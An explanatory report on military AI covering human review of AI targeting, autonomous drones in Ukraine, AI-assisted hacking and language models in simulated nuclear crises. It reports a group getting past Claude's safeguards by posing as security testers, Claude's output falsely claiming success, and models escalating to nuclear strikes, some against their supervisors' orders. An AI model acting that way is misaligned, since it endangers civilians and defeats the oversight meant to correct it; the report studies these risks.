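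| Task | AI's position | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Searching millions of photographs for a face | Ahead | Mugshots; worse with poor images |
| Judging whether two faces match | Level or slightly ahead | 2018 study; some examiners did as well or better |
| Locating a street-level photograph | Ahead | Game images, 2023 |
| Identifying objects in military imagery | Behind | Figures published in 2024, possibly outdated |
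| Racing a drone | Level or ahead | Fixed course, no enemy |
| Dogfighting | Ahead in simulation, unmeasured in the air | Perfect information in the simulation |
| Planning unfamiliar operations in a hurry | Ahead | Best of several tools, prepared data |
| Planning in one's own speciality | Unmeasured | No scored contest with experienced staff |
| Persuading by text | Ahead | Level at human speed and length; most of the effect fades |
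| Persuading face to face | Unmeasured | Experiments used text only |
| Forecasting world events | Behind | October 2025; the gap may have closed |
| Hacking | Unmeasured in direct contests | Has completed some expert-level tasks |
| Judging proportionality | Unmeasured | No agreed right answer |

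## Can people check a system that perceives and reasons better than they do?

Governments that use AI to choose targets or suspects usually have a person approve each decision. This is sensible when the person is better at the task than the system. When the system is better, a reviewer who accepts everything adds nothing, but one who overrules it may replace right answers with wrong ones.

### The reviewer's dilemma in numbers

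Suppose a system classifies 1,000 vehicles as military or civilian and gets 950 right. A reviewer checks every answer and can reverse it. She corrects 25 of the system's 50 errors, but she wrongly reverses 5% of its 950 correct answers, which adds about 47 new errors. The total rises from 50 errors to about 72.

Review reduces the number of errors only if

c × (1 − p) > w × p

Here p is the share of cases the system gets right, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and w is the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overrules. The table shows how small w has to be if she catches half the errors.

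| System's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 without review | Errors she catches | Limit on wrongful overruling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 12.5% |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 0.5% |

If the system is right 99% of the time, a person checking it can wrongly overrule only about one in 200 of its correct answers before she does more harm than good. She has to be this accurate at a task the system usually does better than she does.

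The sum treats all errors as equally bad, but they seldom are. Suppose the system recommends 1,000 strikes, 950 of them on real military targets, and the reviewer can only cancel strikes. At the same rates, she prevents 25 wrong strikes and cancels about 47 right ones. Her review does more good than harm if a wrong strike is at least twice as bad as a missed target. With a system that is 99% accurate, she prevents 5 wrong strikes and cancels about 50 right ones, so a wrong strike would have to be about ten times as bad. Many people would say that killing a family is more than ten times as bad as letting a supply truck escape, but they might hesitate if the truck carried a missile that its crew was about to fire at a city.

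### What the sum leaves out

The reviewer may have information that the system lacks, even if the system is much better at reading satellite images. For example, the reviewer may know that farmers hold a market at a certain crossroads on Thursdays. At Minab, an online search might have revealed the school.

An average is also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. A system that gets 1,000 test cases right could still quite plausibly make a disastrous mistake in about one of every 330 cases. A reviewer who adds 22 minor errors but stops one strike on a hospital is worth having. But a reviewer can help in this way only if people can recognise the disastrous mistakes, and a hospital with a red cross on its roof is easier to recognise than a false intelligence report.

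A system's accuracy does not determine whether anyone should give it a particular order. If the police ask software to find the organisers of a banned trade union, a reviewer is right to throw away its correct answers, even though a calculation based only on accuracy would count each refusal as an error.

### What people do with a machine's advice

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because no alarm went off. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads them to reject good advice. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. As Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin recount in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile crew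 accepted their system's wrong classification of a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both men aboard.

Most early experiments on automation bias involved civilian tasks or pilots. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) gave a military task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

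People who knew almost nothing about AI switched their answers after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Half the advice was correct, though, so switching was not necessarily a mistake. They ran the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so it may not describe today's public well.

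In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong and participants could see enough of the aircraft to tell, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the survey group 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested. The survey group responded in almost the same way to tested and untested advisers.

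This is encouraging, but it does not show that military training made the difference. Participants' background in AI did not predict who would resist wrong advice, and the two groups took part three years apart. The test system was also wrong half the time, and no army would field a system like that. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these mistakes when the automation is consistently accurate. Cadets who resisted wrong advice in a twelve-minute test may therefore still accept it from a system that has been right for six months.

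Kahn and colleagues also report that people rejected correct AI advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets rejected correct advice in about 44% of trials and the public in about 45%. These figures probably exaggerate people's distrust, because they seem to include everyone who kept their first answer after correct advice, even if that answer was already right. The cadets had 516 relevant trials, and the advice would have been correct in about half of them, or roughly 258. The study counts 229 rejections of correct advice, but the cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, so many of their first answers were probably already right.

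There is much more evidence on whether people and AI do better together than apart. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

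The result depended on which one that was. When people were better at the task, adding AI improved on their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding people reduced its performance by 0.54. One research team found both effects using the same design for two different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
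| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, reviewers are least able to correct a system when it is better than they are, which supports the fourth premise. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, which weakens the case for the common proposal that AI should explain itself to its overseers. But the experiments are several years old and mostly concern choices between a few fixed options, and today's models can answer a reviewer's follow-up questions.

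*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from combining people with a more capable model. The study compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with more than 420 people recruited online, using questions that tested knowledge, fact-checking, reading long texts and detecting deception. The model got 68.9% right, and the majority answer of the people who saw each question was right 49.9% of the time. A rule that chose between the two answers based on how confident each side was got 69.3% right.

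The rule gained so little partly because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Someone who always knew which to believe could have reached about 78% accuracy, but the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where it was least sure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%, but mainly because they adopted its correct suggestions rather than caught its mistakes. The participants were not specialists, so an experienced intelligence analyst might do better in her own field.

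### Losing the skill to check

Long before modern AI, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about factories and aircraft. Engineers automate a process because a computer controls it better than a person, and then ask a person to make sure the computer is doing it properly. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." If the computer decides faster and takes more into account, the operator cannot check its reasoning as it works. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, and it is unclear how they would know if human judgement was not good enough for the job in the first place.

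After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a screen where very little happens. An automatic alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. To keep operators attentive, some plants made them write down readings at regular intervals, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without taking them in.

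Operators who only monitor a system can also lose skill because they get little practice, yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong, which usually requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have this experience. Armies may face the same problem. The officers who now check AI-written plans learned to write plans themselves, but later officers who have only approved them may not notice that a plan uses infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather.

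The evidence that AI causes experts to lose skill is mixed, and the best of it comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examine the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. Before their clinics introduced AI that points out these growths, the doctors found at least one in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI.

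But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find growths. It adds that two related measures, including the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, although one would expect them to if the doctors had lost skill.

A Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used the AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but their results afterwards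 did not differ significantly from their results before it. The trial was small and the doctors used the AI for only months, but the results make a fall as large as the one found in Poland seem less likely.

How people use AI help may matter more than whether they have it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who had asked an AI assistant for help did worse after the researchers took it away. This could partly be because weaker solvers asked for more help. But how well people learned depended more on how much they had kept thinking for themselves than on how often they had asked. Bainbridge similarly suggested letting factory operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. An intelligence unit could do the same by having analysts work through some targets each week without the software.

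### What makes a review real

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Overseers who lack the understanding or control to intervene are responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, argue that an untrained or powerless reviewer could be worse than no reviewer, because having one makes the decision look legitimate.

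Reviewers need more time than the 20 seconds one Israeli officer said he spent on each Lavender target. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect, and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. Either way, commanders can give reviewers more time by assigning each of them fewer cases.

Reviewers need evidence from a separate source at least as much as they need time. Ten minutes rereading the same database entry would not have revealed the school at Minab. Reviewers should also form their own judgment before they see the system's answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which seeing a computer-generated score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions led them to treat racial groups less equally, because they anchored on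 the number. The cadets gave their own answer first, which may be one reason so few of them followed wrong advice.

A reviewer also needs the authority to stop a decision without damaging her career. If her superiors judge her by how many cases she clears, each objection counts against her. Paperwork can also discourage objections, as it does for the prosecutors in Shanghai. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring reviewers to give written reasons when they agree as well, and having auditors check a sample of agreements for signs of rubber-stamping.

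None of this shows whether reviewers notice errors, but an army could find out by planting some. Airport security services already do something similar with software that inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag and records whether the screener spots it. Suppose an army hid 40 false targets among its real ones and blocked any strike on them. If reviewers caught 30, their true detection rate would probably be between about 60% and 86%. A separate team could investigate a sample of the targets that reviewers rejected to estimate how often those rejections were wrong. The army would then have both of the reviewer's numbers in the inequality and could work out whether its reviewers were reducing errors or adding to them.

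Planted errors could make reviewers trust the system too little. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. If a system makes ten errors in 1,000 cases and the army plants another ten, reviewers see twice as many errors as the system really makes. They may become more suspicious, and because the system is so accurate, wrongly overruling it even slightly more often could cancel out the benefit. Telling reviewers about each planted error soon afterwards would probably help. It is also hard to plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of.

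### Can other AI systems do the checking?

If people are too slow or not skilled enough to check an AI, another AI could help. Its attention would not lapse after half an hour, and it could spend as long on the thousandth target as on the first. If a targeting system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and a second system catches 90% of them, five errors remain.

This assumes that the two systems fail for different reasons. If 25 of the 50 errors come from an outdated database that both systems use, the second may miss all 25, leaving between 27 and 28 errors in total. Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor and can be fooled by deceptive inputs. An enemy who learns to disguise a missile launcher from one model may also have disguised it from another trained on similar images. Buying the checker from a different company and giving it different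 data would reduce this risk but not remove it.

People also need a reason to trust the second AI. A third could check it, but at some point people have to rely on a system whose work they cannot fully check. They can still choose what to rely on it for. If the checker only reports that a target is invalid, the reviewer has to trust the report. If it finds the school's website and a photograph of children in the playground, she can look at them and understand them herself, even if finding them took more patience than a person has. An AI checker is therefore most useful when it produces evidence that a person can verify, and much less useful when its objection depends on a pattern in thousands of phone records.

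Researchers have tried to extend this approach to harder questions, in work called scalable oversight. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges between them. Another method breaks a hard question into parts that a person can answer. Xu and colleagues tried the second method on the questions their model was least sure about. People's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, but did not rise on detecting deception. The researchers suspect this is because the parts covered what was said in a conversation, while the reviewer needed to know whether somebody in it was lying. That is a serious gap if the review is meant to catch an AI that misleads its users.

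Better checking also does little against deliberate abuse, because a government can instruct both systems to treat journalists as legitimate targets.

### Keep a human decision, or let the system decide and audit it?

One conclusion is that a person should make the decision regardless of how accurate the system is. Test scores come from conditions that may not hold in war, so a commander can rarely be sure that the system is better in a particular case. A person can also refuse an illegal order, and leaders have to take that possibility into account. Finally, human review slows an army down, so the army carries out fewer strikes, which may protect more civilians than a lower error rate would. This last argument is weaker in a defensive war, where each delay may lead to deaths on the army's own side.

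The opposite conclusion is that the better system should decide and people should audit it. If reviewers raise the number of errors from 50 to 72, then insisting on a human decision means accepting 22 extra errors, some of which may be fatal, for the sake of reassurance. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. Officers might not decide each case, but they would still decide what the system is for, how certain it must be before it acts, and when to switch it off. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish correcting single outputs in real time from monitoring a system over days or weeks, which can lead to retraining or redesign.

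Auditors can also use their time better by investigating a random sample of decisions in depth. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a month and its overseers have 500 hours. They could spend three minutes on every decision, or two hours each on 250 chosen at random. In two hours, an auditor could call witnesses, obtain new images and find out what was really there. If 5% of the sample was wrong, the overall error rate would probably be between about 3% and 8%. Auditors might also notice that most errors came from one district or one old database, which someone approving cases one at a time could easily miss.

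But an audit comes after the decision. Someone can still retrieve an intelligence report that the system wrongly put at the bottom of a pile, but nobody can undo a strike. The sample would also have only a 2.5% chance of including any particular disaster, so auditors would have to investigate reports of civilian deaths too. And the government being audited may classify the results or ignore them. Auditing protects people only if the auditors can get the records and force the agency to suspend the system.

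The better choice therefore depends on what the system is deciding. Auditing makes more sense for decisions that are numerous, easy to reverse and mostly factual, such as which intercepted messages to translate first. Reviewing each one would waste staff time and might add errors. Strikes and arrests need a human decision as well as an audit, because the harm is hard or impossible to undo and because somebody must be able to object to the order itself.

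An army could reduce the reviewer's dilemma for strikes by requiring both the person and the system to agree before it attacks, so that either could stop a strike. The army would miss some valid targets, but a reviewer who is worse than the system could not add wrong strikes. The system could also have stopped the crew of the Vincennes. The army would still need reviewers with time and separate evidence, because a person who approves everything leaves the system to decide alone. The arrangement also requires at least a few minutes to object, which the crew of a ship under missile attack may not have.

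## What changes when machines act faster than people can intervene?

A person has almost no time to object in the last seconds of a missile's flight, and an operator cannot approve a strike by a drone that has lost its radio link. An army that wants to use AI in these situations has to decide beforehand what the machine may attack, and nobody can correct a mistake until the strike is over.

### From activation to strike

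People make most of the decisions about an autonomous drone before it takes off. Engineers train image-recognition software on thousands of pictures of its intended targets. Target categories can be as broad as "military truck" or "person", according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Before each flight, the crew loads a route, images of the terrain and the categories to look for.

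In the air, the software locates the drone by comparing the camera's view with the stored images, so it does not need satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam. Over the target area, it gives each object it detects a label and a score, such as "fuel tank, 0.87". If the score is above a threshold the designers chose, the software locks on to the object and steers the drone into it. With a lower threshold, the drone misses fewer real targets but hits more wrong ones.

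The crew chooses a type of target, an area and a time, and the software selects the object to attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, says that the user of such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target.

A commander can still have a fair amount of control over a drone that she cannot call back after launch. If she sends it to attack trucks in a small area over the next ten minutes, and she knows that only enemy trucks are there, the result will probably be what she intended. Her control weakens as the area and the time grow, because a bus may drive in after the launch. A landmine is the extreme case, since it may explode under a farmer decades after the war.

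### Why armies give up the radio link

Russia and Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Both armies have looked for ways round this. Russia was the first to make large-scale use of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, and it has also used drones that relay each other's signals. Ukraine has put more effort into AI on board the drone. A drone with no control link gives the enemy no signal to jam or to trace back to the operator.

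Using many drones at once gives armies another reason to replace operators with computers. Suppose 100 drones reach their targets within the same ten minutes, and each needs two minutes of an operator's attention. That is 200 minutes of work, so the army needs 20 operators at once. It could instead put a small computer in each drone. The computer model found in Russian drones retails from $249, so 100 computers would cost about $25,000.

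Automation is financially attractive even when a person still picks the target. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module that keeps a drone locked on to its target. The company claims that the module makes a drone two to five times as likely to hit and adds 10% to 20% to the drone's cost. Even at the least favourable of these figures, twice the hits for 20% more money, each hit would cost 40% less.

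### What has happened in Ukraine and elsewhere

Most AI-guided attacks in Ukraine are of this second kind. An operator finds a target on video and marks it, and the software steers for the last few seconds even if jamming cuts the link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and both sides use it routinely. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. In its tests that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry says a person decides whether to use the technology.

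There are far fewer documented cases of software choosing the target, and the early ones are doubtful. In 2021, United Nations experts reported that government forces in Libya had used a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, against retreating fighters in 2020. They described it as able to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". The experts did not clearly say that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself or killed anyone, though many news reports called this the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people. The manufacturer said that an operator has to approve an attack.

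A Ukrainian case from about 2024 came to light in June 2026. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026) quotes the drone maker Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". He told New Scientist that ten small drones had flown three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and then searched for targets without any link to a person. Piloted drones later found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck.

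This evidence is thin. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* reports that Kokhanovskyi did not oversee the trial himself and that there is no recording of the attack, so people inferred that the drones had killed the soldiers. Kokhanovskyi also had technology to sell. Speakers at the same press event said that Ukraine's government bans AI in the final stage of an attack. They presumably meant the choice of target, since AI guidance is routine. The defence ministry did not answer questions about the trial or the legal status of such weapons, according to the Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV.

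The best-documented case is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. About six small drones flew towards a petrol station 14 km from the front. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killed civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

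Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes the New York Times investigation that revealed the case, lists the evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and they sent no radio signals. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that Nvidia does not sell these computers in Russia, but resellers do. Russia had not encrypted the data on the computer, so Ukrainian specialists could read the terrain images and the code that listed the drone's targets. They think the drone was looking for propane tanks.

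This is good evidence that the drone flew without a pilot. What happened in the last few seconds is less certain, and almost all of the analysis comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in publicising Russian crimes. Nvidia confirmed that the computers in the newspaper's photographs were its products, but they came from other drones.

People still chose the petrol station as a target. La Nación's *Rusia prueba en Ucrania drones con IA* reports that, according to air-defence officials in the city, Russia has used fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres as test targets. An army may lawfully attack a petrol station that supplies enemy forces, but if this one served only motorists, the attack was unlawful and an abuse, whether or not a pilot was flying the drone. Software can race a drone round a known course as fast as a champion pilot, but this drone's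 software failed to steer it round a building. Because the drone was autonomous, nobody had the chance to steer it away once it was off course.

A human pilot might not have saved the three people either. A UN commission concluded in 2025 that Russian drone pilots around the city of Kherson had deliberately attacked civilians they could see on video. How a machine compares with human pilots therefore depends a great deal on which pilots it is compared with.

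Ukraine is testing similar weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its defence minister, said it had tried a fully autonomous system for several months against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea, without civilian casualties. Larger countries are building more sophisticated aircraft but mostly describe them as under human direction. In June 2026 the US Air Force ordered two models of uncrewed jet into production to fly alongside its fighter pilots, and it calls the first ones semi-autonomous. The manufacturer of one model has switched between two companies' software in mid-flight, so changing how much the aircraft decides may require only a software update. Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 drones, but nobody outside China has verified this.

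### Good and bad reasons to remove the operator

Defence against missiles is probably the strongest case for autonomous weapons. A missile that skims the sea at the speed of sound comes over a warship's horizon about 27 km away and arrives roughly 80 seconds later. At three times that speed, it takes less than half a minute. If the crew had to approve each shot at incoming missiles, they would sometimes be killed before they decided. The American Phalanx gun, which dates from about 1980, can find, track and shoot at missiles by itself once the crew switches it to automatic.

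Even these weapons make mistakes. In 1991, during the Gulf War, a Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at decoys that the battleship USS Missouri had launched and hit the Missouri, though nobody died. The risk to civilians is usually small because the gun shoots at fast objects close to a warship, where there are seldom civilians. An attack drone looking for people in a town has to make much harder distinctions.

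Autonomous drones also keep soldiers out of danger. An operator's radio signals can reveal their position to enemy artillery, and soldiers may be killed attacking a trench that a drone could attack instead. These are strong reasons for a country to use such drones when defending itself against a larger army. Developers add that the software can be more precise than a remote pilot in battle, which is plausible when the pilot's video feed keeps breaking up.

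The same features are useful to a government planning abuses. Software that can recognise a person can also be trained to recognise a kind of person, such as by their clothing. The law allows attacks on fighters because of what they do, but a camera can often show only what they look like. A government that wanted to attack an ethnic or religious minority would not need much accuracy, because it would not care about most of the mistakes. It would also meet fewer refusals, because the crew that launches an autonomous drone may never see anyone, whereas a pilot sees the person she is about to kill and can turn the drone away.

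An autonomous drone also makes it easier for a government to deny responsibility for an attack. The drone sends no signals that investigators could trace to an operator, and its parts may come from an ordinary shop. Even if investigators prove who launched it, the government can blame the software for the choice of target. At Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned what the drone was programmed to look for only because Russia had left the data unencrypted, which a more careful attacker would not do.

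### Spying at machine speed

AI also speeds up cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. People chose the organisations and approved the most important steps, but Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, often making several requests a second. The group got round Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to be a security company testing its clients' defences.

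If people's time was the group's main limit, having people do only 10% to 20% of the work would let it run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude's output sometimes included false reports of success and people had to check it. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders could not verify much of its account.

An analyst who reads last night's alerts in the morning may still stop a human intruder who works over several days, but is unlikely to stop an automated one that finishes in an hour. Defenders therefore have a reason to let software respond without human approval, for example by disconnecting any computer that behaves strangely. This usually does little harm, but if the computer controls a hospital's ventilators, disconnecting it may do more harm than the intruder would.

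Espionage can also look like preparation for war. An intruder who can copy a power company's files may also be able to switch off the power. A government that finds foreign software moving quickly through its grid may not know whether to expect stolen files or a blackout, and may not have much time to find out.

### When two fast systems respond to each other

Suppose two armies face each other across a border, and each answers the other's last action with one *r* times as strong. After *n* exchanges:

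strength of the response = rⁿ × strength of the first action

If each response is 0.8 times as strong as the action before it (*r* = 0.8), the exchange dies down, and after ten rounds the response is about a tenth as strong as the first action. If *r* is 1.2, it is about six times as strong. When people take a day to make each response, leaders have ten days to notice the escalation and telephone each other. When software responds every two seconds, leaders have 20 seconds, which is no time to stop the exchange, even if the software's responses are no stronger than people's would be.

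Something like this happened on the American stock market on 6 May 2010. According to the regulators' report, an investment company used a program to sell contracts worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate that depended on trading volume but not on price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them on to each other, and the increased volume made the first program sell faster. In 14 seconds, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points that afternoon, about 9%, then regained most of the final drop within minutes. Economists still dispute how much of this the selling program caused, but nobody seems to have wanted the whole market to collapse.

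The contracts' prices began to recover after the exchange automatically stopped trading in them for five seconds. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most absurd trades. War has no equivalent of an exchange that can make both sides stop, and nobody can undo a strike. Trading firms also run their programs every day and can learn from small failures, whereas two armies' systems may meet for the first time in a crisis.

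In other ways, the comparison with a flash crash makes war look more dangerous than it is. Armies can keep their systems separate, and ships and troops take hours or days to move. The exchanges most like a flash crash would probably involve hacking, jamming and short-range air defence. They could do serious damage before anyone intervened, but someone would usually still have to order a larger war. The more worrying case is a leader who gives that order because of a false software warning that the other side already has.

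### Language models in simulated crises

Leaders may also ask AI what to do in a crisis, so researchers have tested what language models recommend. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which five models made decisions for invented countries. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most took violent or nuclear action in rare cases. These models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now very old, but the same paper also cites a 2025 study by Xu and co-authors that reported similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not solve the problem.

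In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, for a total of 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose what they would actually do, without seeing the other's choice. Their options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the affected side knew about it. Each model played 14 sides, including both sides of the game against itself.

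| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Payne writes in the main text that GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action both times and that the accident rule turned it into all-out war, but some of the footnotes describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

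No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in one of its six open-ended games, but in all eight of its games with a deadline. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not be the whole explanation. Still, the result suggests that a model that seems cautious in a test without a deadline may not be cautious in a crisis, when officials would be most tempted to rely on it.

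The obvious objection is that these are simulations, not real decisions. Nobody dies if a model chooses nuclear war, and a game with a winner encourages players to try to win. Human players are also bolder in war games than leaders are in office, so Payne's results would be easier to interpret if experts had played the same games. In the closest comparison, Lamparth and co-authors found that language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, but that game had no nuclear options.

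The design of the test matters a great deal. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, with variations, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, but no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9%. One of the models, GPT-5.2, also played in Payne's games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. An independent 1.9% chance on each turn would lead to nuclear use in about a quarter of games. GPT-5.2 reached it in nearly two-thirds, so the longer contest probably made it more aggressive.

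The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question five times, with the options in a different order each time, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues also cite research that found some models recommended a nuclear strike much less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. So neither study can predict what a model would advise in a real crisis, but both provide good reason not to act on a single answer, as a hurried official might.

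### What nuclear states have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which does not officially admit to having such weapons.

These promises are valuable because machines have been wrong about nuclear attacks before. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to decide whether the warning was real. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. He was right, as the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

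But the promises cover only the decision to launch, and AI can influence that decision long before it is made. A president who is told that an attack is 97% certain and that he has six minutes still decides for himself, but he hardly has meaningful control. There are also no inspections to check that states keep the promises. A state may see some advantage in breaking them, because an enemy may find a threat of automatic retaliation more believable than one that depends on a frightened leader. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz that supports this.

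### Why both sides may delegate

Two states may both prefer a world where people decide when to fire, yet still hand the decision to machines. In the table, each state either keeps people in the decision or delegates it to software. The first number in each cell is the result's value to state A, and the second is its value to state B.

| | B keeps people in the decision | B delegates |
|---|:---:|:---:|
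| **A keeps people in the decision** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps people in the decision, A can get 4 instead of 3 by delegating, because its weapons will fire first. If B delegates, A gets 2 by also delegating but only 1 by keeping people in the decision. A is better off delegating in either case, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore delegate and get 2, although they would each have gotten 3 if both had kept people in the decision. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

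The numbers are invented, and delegating alone may be worth less than 4. Drones that nobody can recall may hit their own side or kill civilians and alienate allies. Suppose this reduces the value to 2.5. A now does better to keep people in the decision as long as it is confident enough that B will. If *p* is the probability that B does, A should keep people in the decision when

3p + 1 × (1 − p) > 2.5p + 2 × (1 − p)

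which means that *p* must be more than two-thirds. This is easier than a prisoner's dilemma, but rivals on the brink of war rarely trust each other that much.

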